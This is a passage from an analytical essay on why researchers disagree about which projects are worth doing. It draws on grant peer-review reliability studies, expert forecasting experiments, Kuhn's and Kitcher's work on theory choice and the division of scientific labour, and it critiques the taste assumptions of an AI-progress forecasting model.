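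A more serious problem is that the 61% is inconsistent with another figure Ward and colleagues report. Their full model explains 42% of the variance in ratings, yet the shares they give to judges, papers and journals add up to 68%. The likeliest explanation is that they added up the variances of the slopes, which depend on the units of the six factors, without converting them into variance in ratings. Adding the slopes also improved the model's fit much less than adding journals had, which would be odd if the slopes explained half of the variation. If they made this mistake, the 42% implies that the slopes account for about 7% of the variance, severity for 21%, and papers and journals for 13%. Judges would still matter more than papers and journals together, but by about two to one rather than nearly nine to one.

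It is also unclear how far the slopes reflect differences in what judges value, because the same judge chose both the tags and the rating. Someone excited by a paper may tag it as a new finding because they already think it is exceptional. When the researchers shuffled the tags at random among the ratings, the slopes' share fell from 49% to 0.6%. This shows that tags and ratings are related, but shuffling would also break a link that arose from the judge's excitement.

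*Inter-rater reliability and convergent validity of F1000Prime peer review* (2014) is an earlier study of the same platform, then called F1000Prime. It reports mostly low agreement among members who rated the same paper, regardless of how many members rated it. This supports the more modest conclusion that the platform's judges often disagree.

### What causes the errors, and what reduces them

Misreading is the most obvious cause of error and accounted for 17% of the coded disagreements in *TASTE*. More careful reading should help, but the measured benefit is small. In the Norwegian data, in-depth reviewers, who had more responsibility for evaluating an application, disagreed about 6% less than ordinary panel members. The funders did not assign these roles at random, so the difference may have other causes.

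Haste could in theory have a similar effect, but there is little evidence that it does. At NeurIPS 2014, reviews submitted after the deadline were shorter, with higher scores and lower confidence. Cortes and Lawrence had too little data to tell whether lateness also reduced agreement between the committees.

An average proposal may look better after a poor one, so the order of the items can affect their scores. None of the studies discussed here measures how much this changes judgements of research. Giving each rater a different random order is still a sensible precaution, because a shared order may push all the raters' scores in the same direction and make the error look like agreement.

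Raters may also use the same scale differently. On the NIH's nine-point scale, 1 is the best score and 5 means a good proposal, but a professor used to marking essays may treat 5 as a fail. An anchored scale, which describes what each score means, should reduce this problem if raters learn the descriptions. *Grant Peer Review* (Sattler, McKnight and colleagues, 2015) tested this with 75 public health professors, some of whom watched an 11-minute training video. The participants then matched four of the NIH's descriptions to scores. Those who had seen the video got 74% right and had a reliability of 0.89, compared with 35% and 0.61 for the others. Experienced reviewers did no better than novices.

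The professors did not review any proposals, though, so the experiment shows only that training can teach people what the scores mean. The professors could still disagree about which description fits a real proposal. In *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review*, Hesselberg, Fostervold and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 42 reviewers at a Norwegian funder to receive either general feedback on the previous funding round or individual feedback on their own reviewing. Agreement on scores remained very low in both groups, and neither kind of feedback worked better. A Cochrane review, a systematic survey of medical evidence, found only ten controlled trials of training for grant and journal reviewers, and no clear evidence that any method worked.

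Forced ranking has better evidence behind it. *Ranking versus rating in peer review of research grant applications* (Tamblyn, Girard and colleagues, 2023) covers 3,156 applications to Canada's health research funder. Reviewers graded each application, sorted their batch by score, and then adjusted the order and broke any ties. Reliability was 0.54 for scores and 0.59 for ranks in the first stage, where reviewers judged the applicants. It was 0.25 for scores and 0.38 for ranks in the second stage, where they judged the research plans of the applicants who had got through.

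Ranking removes the effect of reviewers' severity and makes them choose between proposals they had scored equally. In the first stage, 84% of reviewers had at least one tie to break. But ranking is fair only if reviewers receive batches of similar quality, because a good proposal in an excellent batch will get a low rank. Ranks also don't show whether the best proposal is good. *A new approach to grant review assessments* (Gallo, Pearce and colleagues, 2023) proposes collecting scores first and ranks second, then analysing them together. This would keep information about absolute quality while settling the ties.

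Calibration sessions, in which raters discuss how to use the scale, have had less encouraging results. *‘Your comments are meaner than your score’* (Pier, Raclaw and colleagues, 2017) analysed recordings of the recreated NIH panels, where discussion raised agreement within panels but not between them. The recordings suggest that this was partly because each panel settled on its own version of the scale when it discussed what the scores meant. In an earlier Finnish experiment, where two panels reviewed the same 65 applications, discussion did not improve reliability either.

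NIH procedure also encourages agreement that may not reflect a change of mind. The three reviewers assigned to an application announce their final scores, and everyone else on the panel is expected to score within the range of those scores or say openly that they will not. Some people may stay within the range to avoid drawing attention.

Independent rating before discussion preserves a record of what raters thought before they influenced one another, so organisers can see whether the discussion corrected a misreading or merely brought people into line with a confident colleague. It does not make the raters more accurate. To calibrate reviewers, Schmaling and Gallo suggest having them score practice proposals and discuss their differences before they score the real ones independently. Using the same practice proposals for every panel might keep the panels' standards from diverging, but nobody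 in these studies tested that.

### Why pattern differences are not all error

Kahneman and his co-authors define noise as variation in judgements that ought to be the same, but it is not obvious that two good researchers ought to prefer the same project. In the worked example, Rater 3 may have put Proposal B above A because they misread A, because they know that A's method has already failed elsewhere, or because they believe that B addresses a more important problem. The numbers in the table would be the same in all three cases.

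*Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) attributes low agreement mainly to reviewers emphasising different aspects of a proposal, rather than to incompetence. Some of the results above fit this view. Schmaling and Gallo's reviewers all read short summaries that spelled out the weaknesses, so they had little to misread. Yet the standard deviation of their overall scores was 1.35 points for the proposal with a risky approach and 0.93 for the outstanding one. The outstanding proposal's scores had less room to vary because they were close to the end of the scale, but reviewers probably also differed over how much a known risk should count.

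Expertise can increase disagreement too. In the Norwegian data, reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the subject disagreed about 15% more than other reviewers, although Hesselberg and colleagues had predicted the opposite. Experts may notice problems that informed people reasonably disagree about. They may also receive the most complicated applications, so the result does not prove that their knowledge caused the extra disagreement.

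Cortes and Lawrence warn against trying to remove all subjectivity from reviewing. Two committees that accepted papers based on their number of references would agree perfectly but make poor choices. They argue that any committee will make mistakes, and that some variation may be useful because it can stop the same kind of paper from being rejected every time.

Asking a rater to judge again can help distinguish error from a considered difference. If Rater 3's preference for B disappears after two weeks without new information, it was probably occasion noise. If it disappears when someone points out a misread paragraph, it was a mistake. A preference that survives both checks is more likely to reflect something the rater knows or cares about, and treating it as noise would discard that information.

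## Differences in knowledge, experience and skill

If a rater's preference stays the same after rereading and in a second sitting, it may rest on something the rater knows and others don't. In *TASTE*, gaps in reading and conflicting empirical expectations accounted for 32% of the coded disagreements. Some researchers may also judge the same information better than others because they have more practice or talent. The evidence gives only modest support to the idea that knowledge and skill explain most of the spread. Knowing a subject changes scores a little, and in the largest test of academics' forecasts, senior people were no more accurate than junior ones. If knowledge and skill did explain most of the spread, the sensible response to disagreement would be to find the right expert and ignore the rest.

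### Knowing the subject

Experts often review the most complicated proposals, which makes it hard to tell how their knowledge affects their reviews. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, avoided this by assigning proposals to reviewers at random. They helped a US medical school run a competition for research ideas on diseases of the endocrine system, which produces hormones, and received 150 proposals of about six pages each. Each of 142 researchers from the school scored 15 proposals from 1 to 10 for likely impact, without knowing who had written them or who else was scoring them.

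A librarian tagged each proposal with terms from the standard index of medical subjects. The team measured the intellectual distance between each proposal and evaluator by comparing these terms with those on the evaluator's own papers. Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own work. After adjusting for the quality of each proposal and the severity of each evaluator, the team estimated that scores were 0.86 points higher for the most distant pairings than for the closest, with a standard error of 0.33.

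Boudreau and colleagues call the effect strikingly large, and it could certainly decide whether a proposal near the funding line gets funded. But it explains very little of the disagreement. They expressed distance as a percentile, so its values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.29. Multiplying this by 0.86 gives 0.25 points, while the scores had a standard deviation of 2.6. Comparing the squares of these two figures shows that distance accounts for about 1% of the variation in scores.

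The evaluators agreed about as little as other grant reviewers do. Differences between proposals explained 26% of the variance, which corresponds to a reliability of about 0.21 for a single evaluator after correcting for chance. Subject-matter distance is a crude measure of knowledge, because two endocrinologists may be equally close to a proposal even if only one has read the paper that undermines it.

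Boudreau and colleagues think the closer evaluators were harsher because experts notice more of a proposal's details, and most of the extra details they notice are flaws. They doubt that evaluators were marking down rivals, partly because this should have hurt conventional proposals too, yet the most unconventional ones did worst. Greater uncertainty among distant evaluators wouldn't explain the difference either, since it would make their scores vary more without changing the average. Krisch, in *Tough Crowd*, describes a 2016 study with a similar result, in which the harshest critiques often came from the reviewers who knew the field best.

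The medical school experiment had no independent measure of the proposals' quality, so it could not establish whether harsher scores were more accurate. Boudreau and colleagues nevertheless suggest that the closest experts' ranking is more meaningful than the whole group's, especially for the best proposals. In a simulation, using the closest experts' scores moved proposals by more than 30 places on average, compared with about 50 places for two unrelated rankings of 150 proposals. If every proposal's closest evaluators were equally harsh, the order would not change, so some of the movement may come from the noise in relying on fewer evaluators.

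The same experiment found a much larger penalty for novelty. The team measured novelty by counting how many pairs of a proposal's index terms had never appeared together in the medical literature. In 689 scores of proposals from within the university, the most novel proposal was predicted to score 2.67 points lower than the least novel, other things being equal. The most novel fifth accounted for most of the penalty, and among the least novel proposals, a little more novelty raised scores.

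Evaluators penalised novelty about equally whether their expertise was near to or far from a proposal's subject, so the penalty does not help explain why they disagreed. It may have led them to make the same mistake. But Boudreau and colleagues cannot rule out that highly novel proposals have worse prospects, in which case the evaluators were right to penalise them.

Judging whether reviewers who work closer to a project's area are more accurate requires a measure of how the research turned out. *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017) used later citations and found that NIH reviewers are both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area. According to a draft of the same paper, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2013), Li linked almost 100,000 applications to the committees that judged them. She measured the quality of both funded and unfunded applications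 by matching each application's title to papers that the applicant published soon afterwards, too early for the grant to have affected them. This was possible because applicants for large NIH grants often propose work they have nearly finished.

Li counted a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant in the previous five years. Good scientists attract more citations, so a simple comparison would have confused being related with being good. Li therefore compared applicants at the same meeting who had the same number of related reviewers, but different numbers of permanent committee members among them. Permanent members have more influence than temporary ones. The online appendix to *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* supports this comparison, because applicants with the same number of related reviewers were of similar quality whether those reviewers were permanent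 or temporary.

Each additional related permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, as much as a quarter of a standard deviation in quality would. Committees also judged these applicants more accurately. The correlation between quality and the committee's decision was over 50% higher for applicants with at least one related permanent member. Li estimates that the quality of funded research would have fallen by 2% to 3% if committees had treated such applicants as strangers. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) gives the published estimate as around 3%.

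Expertise therefore helps on balance, but only slightly. The 3.1% figure also shows that quality had little influence on either reviewers or committees. If the effect is proportional, an application one standard deviation better than another was only about 12% more likely to be funded. Citations are a poor measure of quality, though, so these figures understate how well the committees judged it.

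Li's reviewers favoured work close to their own, while the medical school's evaluators marked it down. These results are compatible, because Li's reviewers knew who the applicants were and had cited them, so they may have been backing people they respected, whereas the medical school's evaluators saw only anonymous ideas. Reviewers may also favour an area because they sincerely think it matters more, even though this preference is a bias when measured against citations. Li quotes one reviewer who says that if "you're not doing neurotoxicology, you're not doing interesting science".

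### How researchers learn taste

Experience should improve taste if researchers find out whether their choices were good, but they often find out late or not at all. Chris Olah, who works on understanding the insides of neural networks, starts his notes *Research Taste Exercises* from the problem that a researcher may spend months on a project before learning whether it was worth choosing. Neel Nanda, who works on the same subject at Google DeepMind, writes in a 2025 post about his research process that people get good at debugging quickly because a bug shows up in minutes, whereas a career contains only so many projects.

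The results are also noisy, because good projects often fail and bad ones sometimes succeed. Suppose projects chosen by one method succeed 20% of the time and projects chosen by a better method succeed 30% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test, a researcher would need to try each method on about 290 projects. This would take a little over two years if they finished a project every working day, but more than 1,700 years if each project took three years.

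The calculation simplifies how people learn, because a failed project usually offers some clue about why it failed, and researchers can also learn from their colleagues' failures. Still, it suggests that experience is worth much more in some fields than in others. Machine learning researchers can test many ideas in days, while a medical researcher who wants to know whether a treatment in middle age prevents dementia may wait decades. Some AI safety proposals concern systems that nobody has built yet, so the researchers who make them may retire before learning whether they were right.

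Researchers mainly learn tactical taste from experiments, even fast ones. An overnight run can show that a change to the training method raises a score, but not whether the score was worth raising. Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs, thought many scientists neglected this strategic question. In his 1986 talk *You and Your Research*, he described asking chemists at lunch what the important problems in their field were, and later why they weren't working on them. He set aside Friday afternoons for "great thoughts". This habit gives a researcher more practice at thinking about importance, but no more results to learn from.

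Researchers also get feedback only on directions that someone pursues. A researcher who wrongly expects a method to work will try it and find out, but one who wrongly expects it to fail will not try it and will never discover the mistake. Jerker Denrell and James March called this the hot stove effect in 2001, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and then avoided cold ones too.

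Luck in early experience can lead equally able researchers to disagree. Suppose 100 of them each try a method that works on half of all problems, and anyone whose first attempt fails gives it up. About 50 will abandon the method and continue to underrate it. The others will keep using it and eventually learn its true success rate. Ten years later, the two groups may appear to have different tastes, although they began with only a difference in luck on their first attempt.

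Rejection by a funder has a similar effect. Boudreau and colleagues cite an estimate that applicants abandon a third to a half of their rejected projects. Reviewers who turn down a good idea may therefore never see it succeed, and if they tend to reject the most novel ideas, they will learn the least about those.

Olah and Nanda recommend using a mentor's judgement as a faster source of feedback. In one of Olah's exercises, a researcher lists possible projects, asks a mentor to rate them and discusses the differences. Nanda suggests guessing what a mentor will say before asking. A student could get dozens of ratings this way in an afternoon, instead of waiting years for a few results.

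A student risks learning a mentor's mistakes and personal preferences along with the mentor's knowledge. If two mentors agree on 60% of pairs of proposals, a student who perfectly imitates one will agree with the other on only 60%. Asking several mentors would help students tell widely shared judgements from individual quirks, but it cannot correct errors that a whole field shares, which only results can expose.

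AI models have an advantage here, at least in fields with many recorded results. The leaderboard dataset of Mule and colleagues contains far more comparisons between ideas than a researcher could test in a lifetime. But the dataset has the same selective feedback problem, because leaderboards don't include ideas that nobody tried.

### Whether senior researchers forecast better

DellaVigna and Pope (2018), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, found no sign that senior academics make better predictions than junior ones, as we would expect if experience improved judgement. Their 2017 draft describes the experiment in detail. Nearly 10,000 online workers pressed two keys alternately for ten minutes, under 18 conditions. Some conditions varied the pay, while others used psychological motivators such as comparison with other workers. The researchers told 208 economists and psychologists the results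 of three conditions and asked them to forecast workers' average score in each of the other 15.

Full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors, and the third of experts with the fewest citations did best. Senior experts did not rush the task, and controlling for the time they spent did not change the result. Experts who had written a paper on the subject of a condition were no better at forecasting it, and the data rule out an improvement of more than 9 points, about 5% of the typical error. Experts who had run studies on the same online platform were no more accurate than those who had not.

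Averaging several forecasts improved accuracy far more than choosing a distinguished forecaster. The average of all 208 forecasts was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasters. Its typical error was 93 points, about 5% of the workers' average score, compared with 169 points for a single expert.

The size of the gain shows how much of the error the experts shared. If errors follow a bell curve, the squared error of an average of *n* forecasts is roughly

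shared error + (individual error ÷ *n*)

where both terms are squared quantities. The figures for one expert and for all 208 imply a shared part of about 8,550 and an individual part of about 20,000. The formula then predicts the results for groups of five and 20 quite closely.

| Experts in the average | Error that DellaVigna and Pope report | Error from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 169 | 169 (used to fit the formula) |
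| 5 | 114 | 112 |
| 20 | 99 | 98 |
| 208 | 93 | 93 (used to fit the formula) |

About 70% of a single expert's squared error was specific to that expert, and averaging only five people removed most of it. The group shared the other 30%, so the average of even an unlimited number of similar experts would still be wrong by about 92 points.

Research taste depends more on ranking options than on predicting exact values, and the experts ranked the conditions no better than amateurs did. The typical expert's forecasts had a rank correlation of about 0.4 with the results, which is equivalent to ordering roughly 63% of pairs of conditions correctly. Undergraduates, business students and online workers did about as well. When DellaVigna and Pope averaged each group's forecasts, the rank correlation was 0.95 for the online workers and 0.83 for the experts. With only 15 conditions to rank, this doesn't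 prove that the online workers were better, but it gives no evidence that the experts were.

The study did find differences in skill, since forecasters who did well on one condition tended to do well on others. DellaVigna and Pope used accuracy on some conditions, along with measures of effort and confidence, to pick out the most promising fifth of the undergraduates and doctoral students. These students beat the academic experts by 15% on forecasts that hadn't been used to select them. Selecting among the experts in the same way gave a smaller improvement, perhaps because nearly all of them already understood the task reasonably well. Past accuracy on the same kind of question therefore predicted performance better than status did, although the experts had expected highly cited colleagues to do best.

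Forecasting how fast people press buttons is very different from choosing a research programme. The experts spent 21 minutes on average, and DellaVigna and Pope acknowledge that experts might do better in areas with more prior studies or with complicated institutions to understand. The results the experts were trying to predict were at least fairly stable. Chicago Booth's *Why Experts Are Often Bad at Predicting Test Results* describes a follow-up in which the two researchers changed who took part, replaced the button-pressing with a coding exercise, and found similar results.

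Recent work on AI research also offers little evidence that experts differ greatly in skill. The experts whom Wen, Si and colleagues recruited in 2025 predicted research results less accurately than a language model did, so their expertise did not guarantee accuracy. In *TASTE*, individual raters agreed with the others between 45% and 61% of the time, but chance could explain this spread. Each rater took part in only about 74 comparisons. With so few, ten raters with the same underlying agreement rate would typically differ by about 18 percentage points from highest to lowest, slightly more than the 16 that Baig and colleagues observed. Real differences in judgement may exist, but this test was too small to detect them.

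### Why success is weak evidence of skill

Many researchers believe in large differences in taste because some scientists succeed again and again. Hamming used this argument against people who attribute scientific success to luck. He accepted that luck plays a part in any one discovery, but pointed out that the same people often make several.

Repeated success is better evidence than a single success, but some people will succeed repeatedly by chance. Suppose 1,000 equally skilled researchers each take on five projects, each with a 10% chance of becoming a major success. About nine will have at least three major successes. Someone who interviewed only those nine would hear convincing accounts of how they chose their problems, and might never learn that hundreds of others chose in the same way and had no major successes.

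A scientist's successes are also not independent. An early success brings grants, students and computing power, which make the next success more likely. If two laboratories choose experiments equally well, one that can afford 30 experiments will on average produce three times as many discoveries as one that can afford ten. Dividing successes by money or computing power would help, but funders may have given more to the better-funded laboratory because its leader had good taste.

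Someone who began working on neural networks shortly before the field became successful will have a better record than an equally able colleague who chose a field that stalled. Comparing people only within a field removes this advantage. But entering the right field early may be the best example of strategic taste, in which case the comparison removes some of the skill as well as the luck. A single career contains too few choices of field to distinguish the two.

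DellaVigna and Pope avoided these problems by asking everyone to forecast the same 15 results with the same information. *TasteVal* similarly holds the problem and the computing budget constant. Neither method tests whether someone can pick a field.

### How large the gap might be

Some forecasts of AI progress depend heavily on the size of the skill gap. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) forecasts how quickly AI systems will take over AI research. It treats research taste as the value a researcher gets from each experiment. In the model, AI first automates coding, then has to match the taste of the best human researcher before it can make human researchers unnecessary. How long that takes depends partly on how good AI taste is when coding is fully automated and how fast it improves afterwards.

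Taste matters even more after that point. Computing power for experiments is limited, so faster coding helps less and less, while better taste gets more out of each experiment. The modellers think that if AI systems start improving themselves ever faster without extra computing power, better taste will be the main cause. In the model, this acceleration happens if taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find.

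The forecast therefore needs a number for how much taste varies. People discussing the model online have cited a ratio of 3.7 between the taste of a top researcher and that of the median one, and treated the top researcher as about three standard deviations above the median. If each standard deviation multiplies taste by the same factor, that factor is the cube root of 3.7, or about 1.55.

One of the model's later milestones is an AI researcher whose lead over the best human is twice the best human's lead over the median. That would put it nine standard deviations above the median, and its taste would be about 50 (3.7³) times as good as the median researcher's. If the ratio between the best human's taste and the median were 2 instead of 3.7, the AI's taste would be only eight times as good. A modest error in a guess about human researchers therefore becomes a very large error in a forecast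 about AI. The model also limits taste in ways that slow this growth, so the real calculation is less extreme, but one commenter reasonably asked whether anyone could know what nine standard deviations would mean.

The evidence for these assumptions is thin. The modellers say that only some of their inputs rest on data and that the others are intuitive guesses. In the discussion, they defended the exponential shape with a survey of 12 people, but warned against relying heavily on the survey. If the shape is right, taste grows at the same rate per standard deviation between the 90th percentile and the top as between the median and the top. By the survey's median answers, the first rate was 1.01 times the second if the top researcher is the best of 1,000, and 0.95 times if the top researcher is the best of 100. This is consistent with an exponential, but only within the human range. The answers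 are also opinions, and people judge their colleagues' taste largely by track records, which reflect luck and resources as well as taste.

Pay is no better as a measure. Epoch AI's *Economics of superstar AI researchers* estimates that the best-paid AI researchers earn over $30 million a year, compared with about $50,000 for a postdoctoral researcher. It calls vastly superior ability the naive explanation for this gap. A small advantage can be very valuable to a company that spends enough on research. For example, someone whose decisions made a $3 billion research budget 1% more productive would be worth $30 million a year.

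The same commenter also objected that the model averages the taste of everyone in a laboratory, which gives the best researchers very little weight. In a laboratory of 1,000 people whose taste follows the model's curve, average taste is about 1.1 times the median, so the total is about 1,100 times the median. The top three people have about 3.7 times the median each, or 11 together, which is 1% of the total. Yet in many laboratories, those three may decide what most of the others work on.

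This could change the forecast substantially. With averaging, replacing the whole staff with AI systems as good as the best human would raise the laboratory's taste from 1.1 to 3.7. If the best human already made every important decision, the same replacement would not improve taste. The real gain is presumably somewhere in between, because leaders choose broad directions and leave many smaller choices to their staff. The modellers accepted that a different way of combining people would be better but said they had run out of time to add one. A fully realistic version would also need to track how much computing power each person controls.

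Researchers could estimate the ratio directly by giving many people the same problems and the same computing budget, then comparing the best with the median. *TasteVal* uses this kind of task but requires only two people per problem, which is far too few to estimate the median or the top of the range.

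## Disagreement about what makes research worth doing

Researchers who know the same facts and judge them equally well can still choose different projects, because they want different things from research. In *TASTE*, 21% of the coded disagreements were mainly about how to judge or weigh importance, tractability and novelty. If such differences are legitimate, some disagreement would remain even with perfect information, and a test with one correct answer would mark some good judgements wrong.

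The argument that they are legitimate goes like this:

- Researchers judge a project by several criteria.
- The criteria often conflict, so one project is better by one criterion and its rival is better by another.
- Neither the facts nor any shared rule fixes exactly how much each criterion should count.
- Two researchers can therefore agree on every fact, rank two projects in opposite orders, and both be reasonable.

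### Shared criteria, different weights

The best-known defence of this view is the historian of science Thomas Kuhn's 1977 essay *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*. Kuhn lists five marks of a good theory: it is accurate, consistent with itself and with other accepted theories, broad in scope, simple, and fruitful, meaning that it leads to new findings. He thinks scientists share these criteria, but that the criteria are imprecise and often conflict.

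One of Kuhn's examples is the 18th-century dispute between two theories of burning, one involving oxygen and the other a supposed substance called phlogiston. The oxygen theory explained how weights changed in chemical reactions, while the phlogiston theory explained why metals resemble one another more than their ores do. A chemist who cared only about accuracy still had to decide which of these observations mattered more, and he argues that chemists could disagree about that without violating any of the criteria.

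The dispute over whether the Earth moves is closer to research taste, because astronomers had to choose a theory to work on before the results were in. Copernicus's system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler revised it, more than 60 years after Copernicus died. Ptolemy's system was more consistent with the physics of the time, which assumed a stationary Earth. Copernicus's was simpler only in that it needed one circle per planet, instead of two, to explain the broad pattern of the planets' movements. Predicting a planet's position took just as much work in either system. Astronomers made Copernicus's system accurate only because some of them valued its simpler explanation of the broad pattern.

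The same thing can happen with research proposals. Suppose two researchers agree on how two proposals score out of 10 for importance, tractability and novelty. Researcher 1 gives importance 60% of the weight, and tractability and novelty 20% each. Researcher 2 gives tractability 60%, and the others 20% each. Proposal A scores 9 for importance, 4 for tractability and 5 for novelty, so Researcher 1's total for it is 0.6 × 9 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.2 × 5 = 7.2.

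| | Importance | Tractability | Novelty | Researcher 1's total | Researcher 2's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal A | 9 | 4 | 5 | 7.2 | 5.2 |
| Proposal B | 5 | 8 | 6 | 5.8 | 7.0 |

A smaller difference in weights can also lead to different choices. If novelty always gets 20%, A wins whenever importance gets more than 42.5%. Two people who give importance 45% and 40% would therefore choose differently, even though they might think they shared the same outlook. If they reviewed many proposals, the disagreement would show up as a pattern difference, and rereading the proposals would not remove it.

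No set of weights would justify choosing a proposal that scored 8, 4 and 5 over A, because that proposal is no better than A on any criterion. But screening tends to remove proposals that are worse in every way, so a shortlist will mostly contain trade-offs like the one between A and B.

One objection is that the right weights are often a matter of fact. If both researchers want to prevent as many deaths as possible, they should multiply the deaths each project would prevent by its chance of success and choose the project with the larger result. The researcher whose weights better track that number has better judgement. The objection is good when people share a precise aim, and it suggests that some apparent differences in values are differences in knowledge. But many researchers also value understanding for its own sake, or disagree about how far to favour people alive today over future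 generations, and more data about the projects would not settle these differences.

A more radical objection is that criteria cannot determine a choice at all. *Objectivity, ambiguity and theory choice* discusses the philosopher Samir Okasha's version, which uses the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting. Suppose three proposals rank A, B, C on importance, B, C, A on tractability, and C, A, B on novelty. Then A beats B on two criteria, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, so no proposal wins overall. Arrow's theorem shows that any rule for combining rankings violates at least one of a few desirable conditions. The paper replies that the threat disappears if one takes seriously the subjective role Kuhn gave to individual scientists.

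Another way out is to use grades, which carry more information than rankings. In *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading*, Boyer-Kassem (2026) has scientists grade each theory on each criterion and then combines the grades. The result is a formal version of Kuhn's claim that there is no unique procedure for choosing between theories. Scientists can therefore make different choices, each for good reasons.

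### Risk and personal fit

Researchers may also agree on a project's prospects but differ in how much risk they can take. Suppose one project has a 10% chance of a result worth 100 units, and another has a 90% chance of a result worth 10. The first produces 10 units on average and the second 9.

A funder that backs 100 independent projects should prefer the first kind. It can expect about ten successes, worth 1,000 units in total rather than 900, and is almost certain to get at least one. But a doctoral student has time for only one project, and a project of the first kind has a 90% chance of producing nothing. The student can reasonably choose the safer project while agreeing with the funder about the odds and the payoffs.

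Whether a project is worth doing is also a separate question from whether a particular researcher should do it. A researcher with years of experience in a rare technique may have a 40% chance of success on a project where most people would have 10%. Another may rightly avoid an excellent project because three laboratories are already working on it. If a survey asks only which project is better, some people may answer for the field and others for themselves. Baig and colleagues reduced this ambiguity by asking raters to choose projects for a pair of fellows, although raters could still imagine different fellows.

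### Why a community may want a spread

Researchers who agree on the best approach may still do better as a group if some of them try another. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines that one day in 1787 the evidence favoured the phlogiston theory by 0.51 to 0.49, until an experiment by the chemist Antoine Lavoisier reversed the figures. If all chemists followed the better-supported theory, they would all switch as soon as they heard the news. Kitcher calls this a badly run community because it would always ignore a theory with an almost even chance of being true.

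He makes the point precisely with a model in which *N* chemists want to discover the structure of a molecule and can use either of two methods. If *n* of them use a method, its chance of success is

*p*(1 − e^(−*kn*))

Here *p* is the chance of success with unlimited staff, and *k* measures how quickly extra people help. Each additional person adds less than the one before. Kitcher assumes for simplicity that the two methods cannot both succeed. The best number of people to put on Method 1 is then

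(*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂) ÷ 2*k*

Suppose there are 20 chemists, *k* is 0.2, and the maximum chances of success are 60% for Method 1 and 30% for Method 2. The formula gives 11.7, so about 12 chemists should use Method 1 and 8 should use Method 2.

| Chemists on Method 1 | Chemists on Method 2 | Chance that the community succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 58.9% |
| 15 | 5 | 76.0% |
| 12 | 8 | 78.5% |
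| 10 | 10 | 77.8% |
| 0 | 20 | 29.5% |

Putting all 20 chemists on Method 1 is a mistake, even though it is twice as promising. The last eight would raise its chance of success by only 4 percentage points, whereas they would raise Method 2's by 24. The advantage of splitting the chemists 12 and eight shrinks if both methods can succeed. If their successes were independent, the split would succeed 65% of the time, still better than the 59% from putting everyone on Method 1. A community of only three chemists, however, should put all three on Method 1.

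This can work without anyone directing the chemists. Kitcher supposes that they want a prize for the discovery, and that everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. If all 20 use Method 1, each has a 2.9% chance of winning. Someone who moves to Method 2 alone has a 5.4% chance, so selfish chemists will start to move. They stop when five have switched, and by then the community's chance of success is close to the best possible. Michael Strevens makes a related argument in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003). Science rewards the first person to make a discovery and gives the runners-up little or nothing, and he argues that this apparently unfair rule helps to allocate resources among research programmes in the way that benefits society most.

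Self-interest works less well if a method needs a critical mass of people. Kitcher gives a second formula for this case. If each method needs eight of the 20 chemists to reach its full potential, a chemist who moves to Method 2 alone has a 1.3% chance of the prize, compared with 3% for staying, so nobody moves. But if the head of a laboratory moves with three colleagues, each of the four has a 3.75% chance. Others then gain by following, and the community's chance of success rises from 60% to 85%.

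One might object that a spread is useful only if resources follow the evidence, since a community that kept eight chemists on Method 2 after it had clearly failed would be wasting them. Kitcher's analysis of rival theories agrees. He finds that a community should divide its members if

*p* × *u*₂ > (*q*₁ − *q*₂) × *u*₁

where *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the chances that each theory is true, and *p* is the chance that a true theory will overcome its current problems. The values *u*₂ and *u*₁ are those of settling the dispute and of having had everyone on the true theory from the start. If *p* is 0.5 and *u*₂ is half of *u*₁, dividing is better only until the leading theory's probability reaches 62.5%.

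Prize-seekers do respond to evidence. If new results cut Method 2's maximum chance from 30% to 5%, all of them will return to Method 1. This is a slight overreaction, because ideally four people would stay on Method 2. But this assumes that they know how many people are using each method and how likely each is to work. *Division of Cognitive Labor* reports that when Ryan Muldoon and Michael Weisberg slightly weakened two key assumptions in Kitcher's and Strevens's models, they found qualitatively different behaviour. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) adds that the models assume findings are replicable, while the reward for being first discourages people from checking. A false success could therefore attract researchers to the wrong method.

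Kitcher answers the worry about knowledge by saying that scientists have a rough sense of when a method is overcrowded, and that his probabilities are an ordinary idealisation of that sense. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, gives a better reply. Institutions also affect how scientists are distributed across methods, so a good distribution need not depend only on individual incentives. A funder could pay for replications, for example, or reserve some money for a neglected method and withdraw it if the results are bad. The case for spreading scientists across methods therefore depends on having institutions that actually take such steps.

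A community can benefit when its members work on different things, even if their differences in belief are simply error. Kuhn thought communities need their members to disagree, because a new theory gets a fair test only if some people develop it while others stay with its rival. But Kitcher's chemists agree about everything and still work on different things.

### Scoring choices that have no right answer

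If researchers disagree only because they weigh criteria differently, no single choice is correct. A label from one researcher reflects that researcher's weights, and a majority vote reflects the most popular ones. A test can still score some answers as wrong, such as a preference that rests on a misreading or favors a proposal that is worse on every criterion. For other answers, it can only compare a model's choices with the range of choices that informed people make.

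Three studies from 2026 use what researchers actually did as a reference point in this way. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, used individual decisions. From 19 machine learning papers, they made 80 pairs of possible next steps. In each pair, one step was a direction the paper's authors had recommended, and the other, called the distractor, was a plausible step from a similar paper. Eight models read a summary of each project and chose between the two steps twice, with the order of the options reversed the second time.

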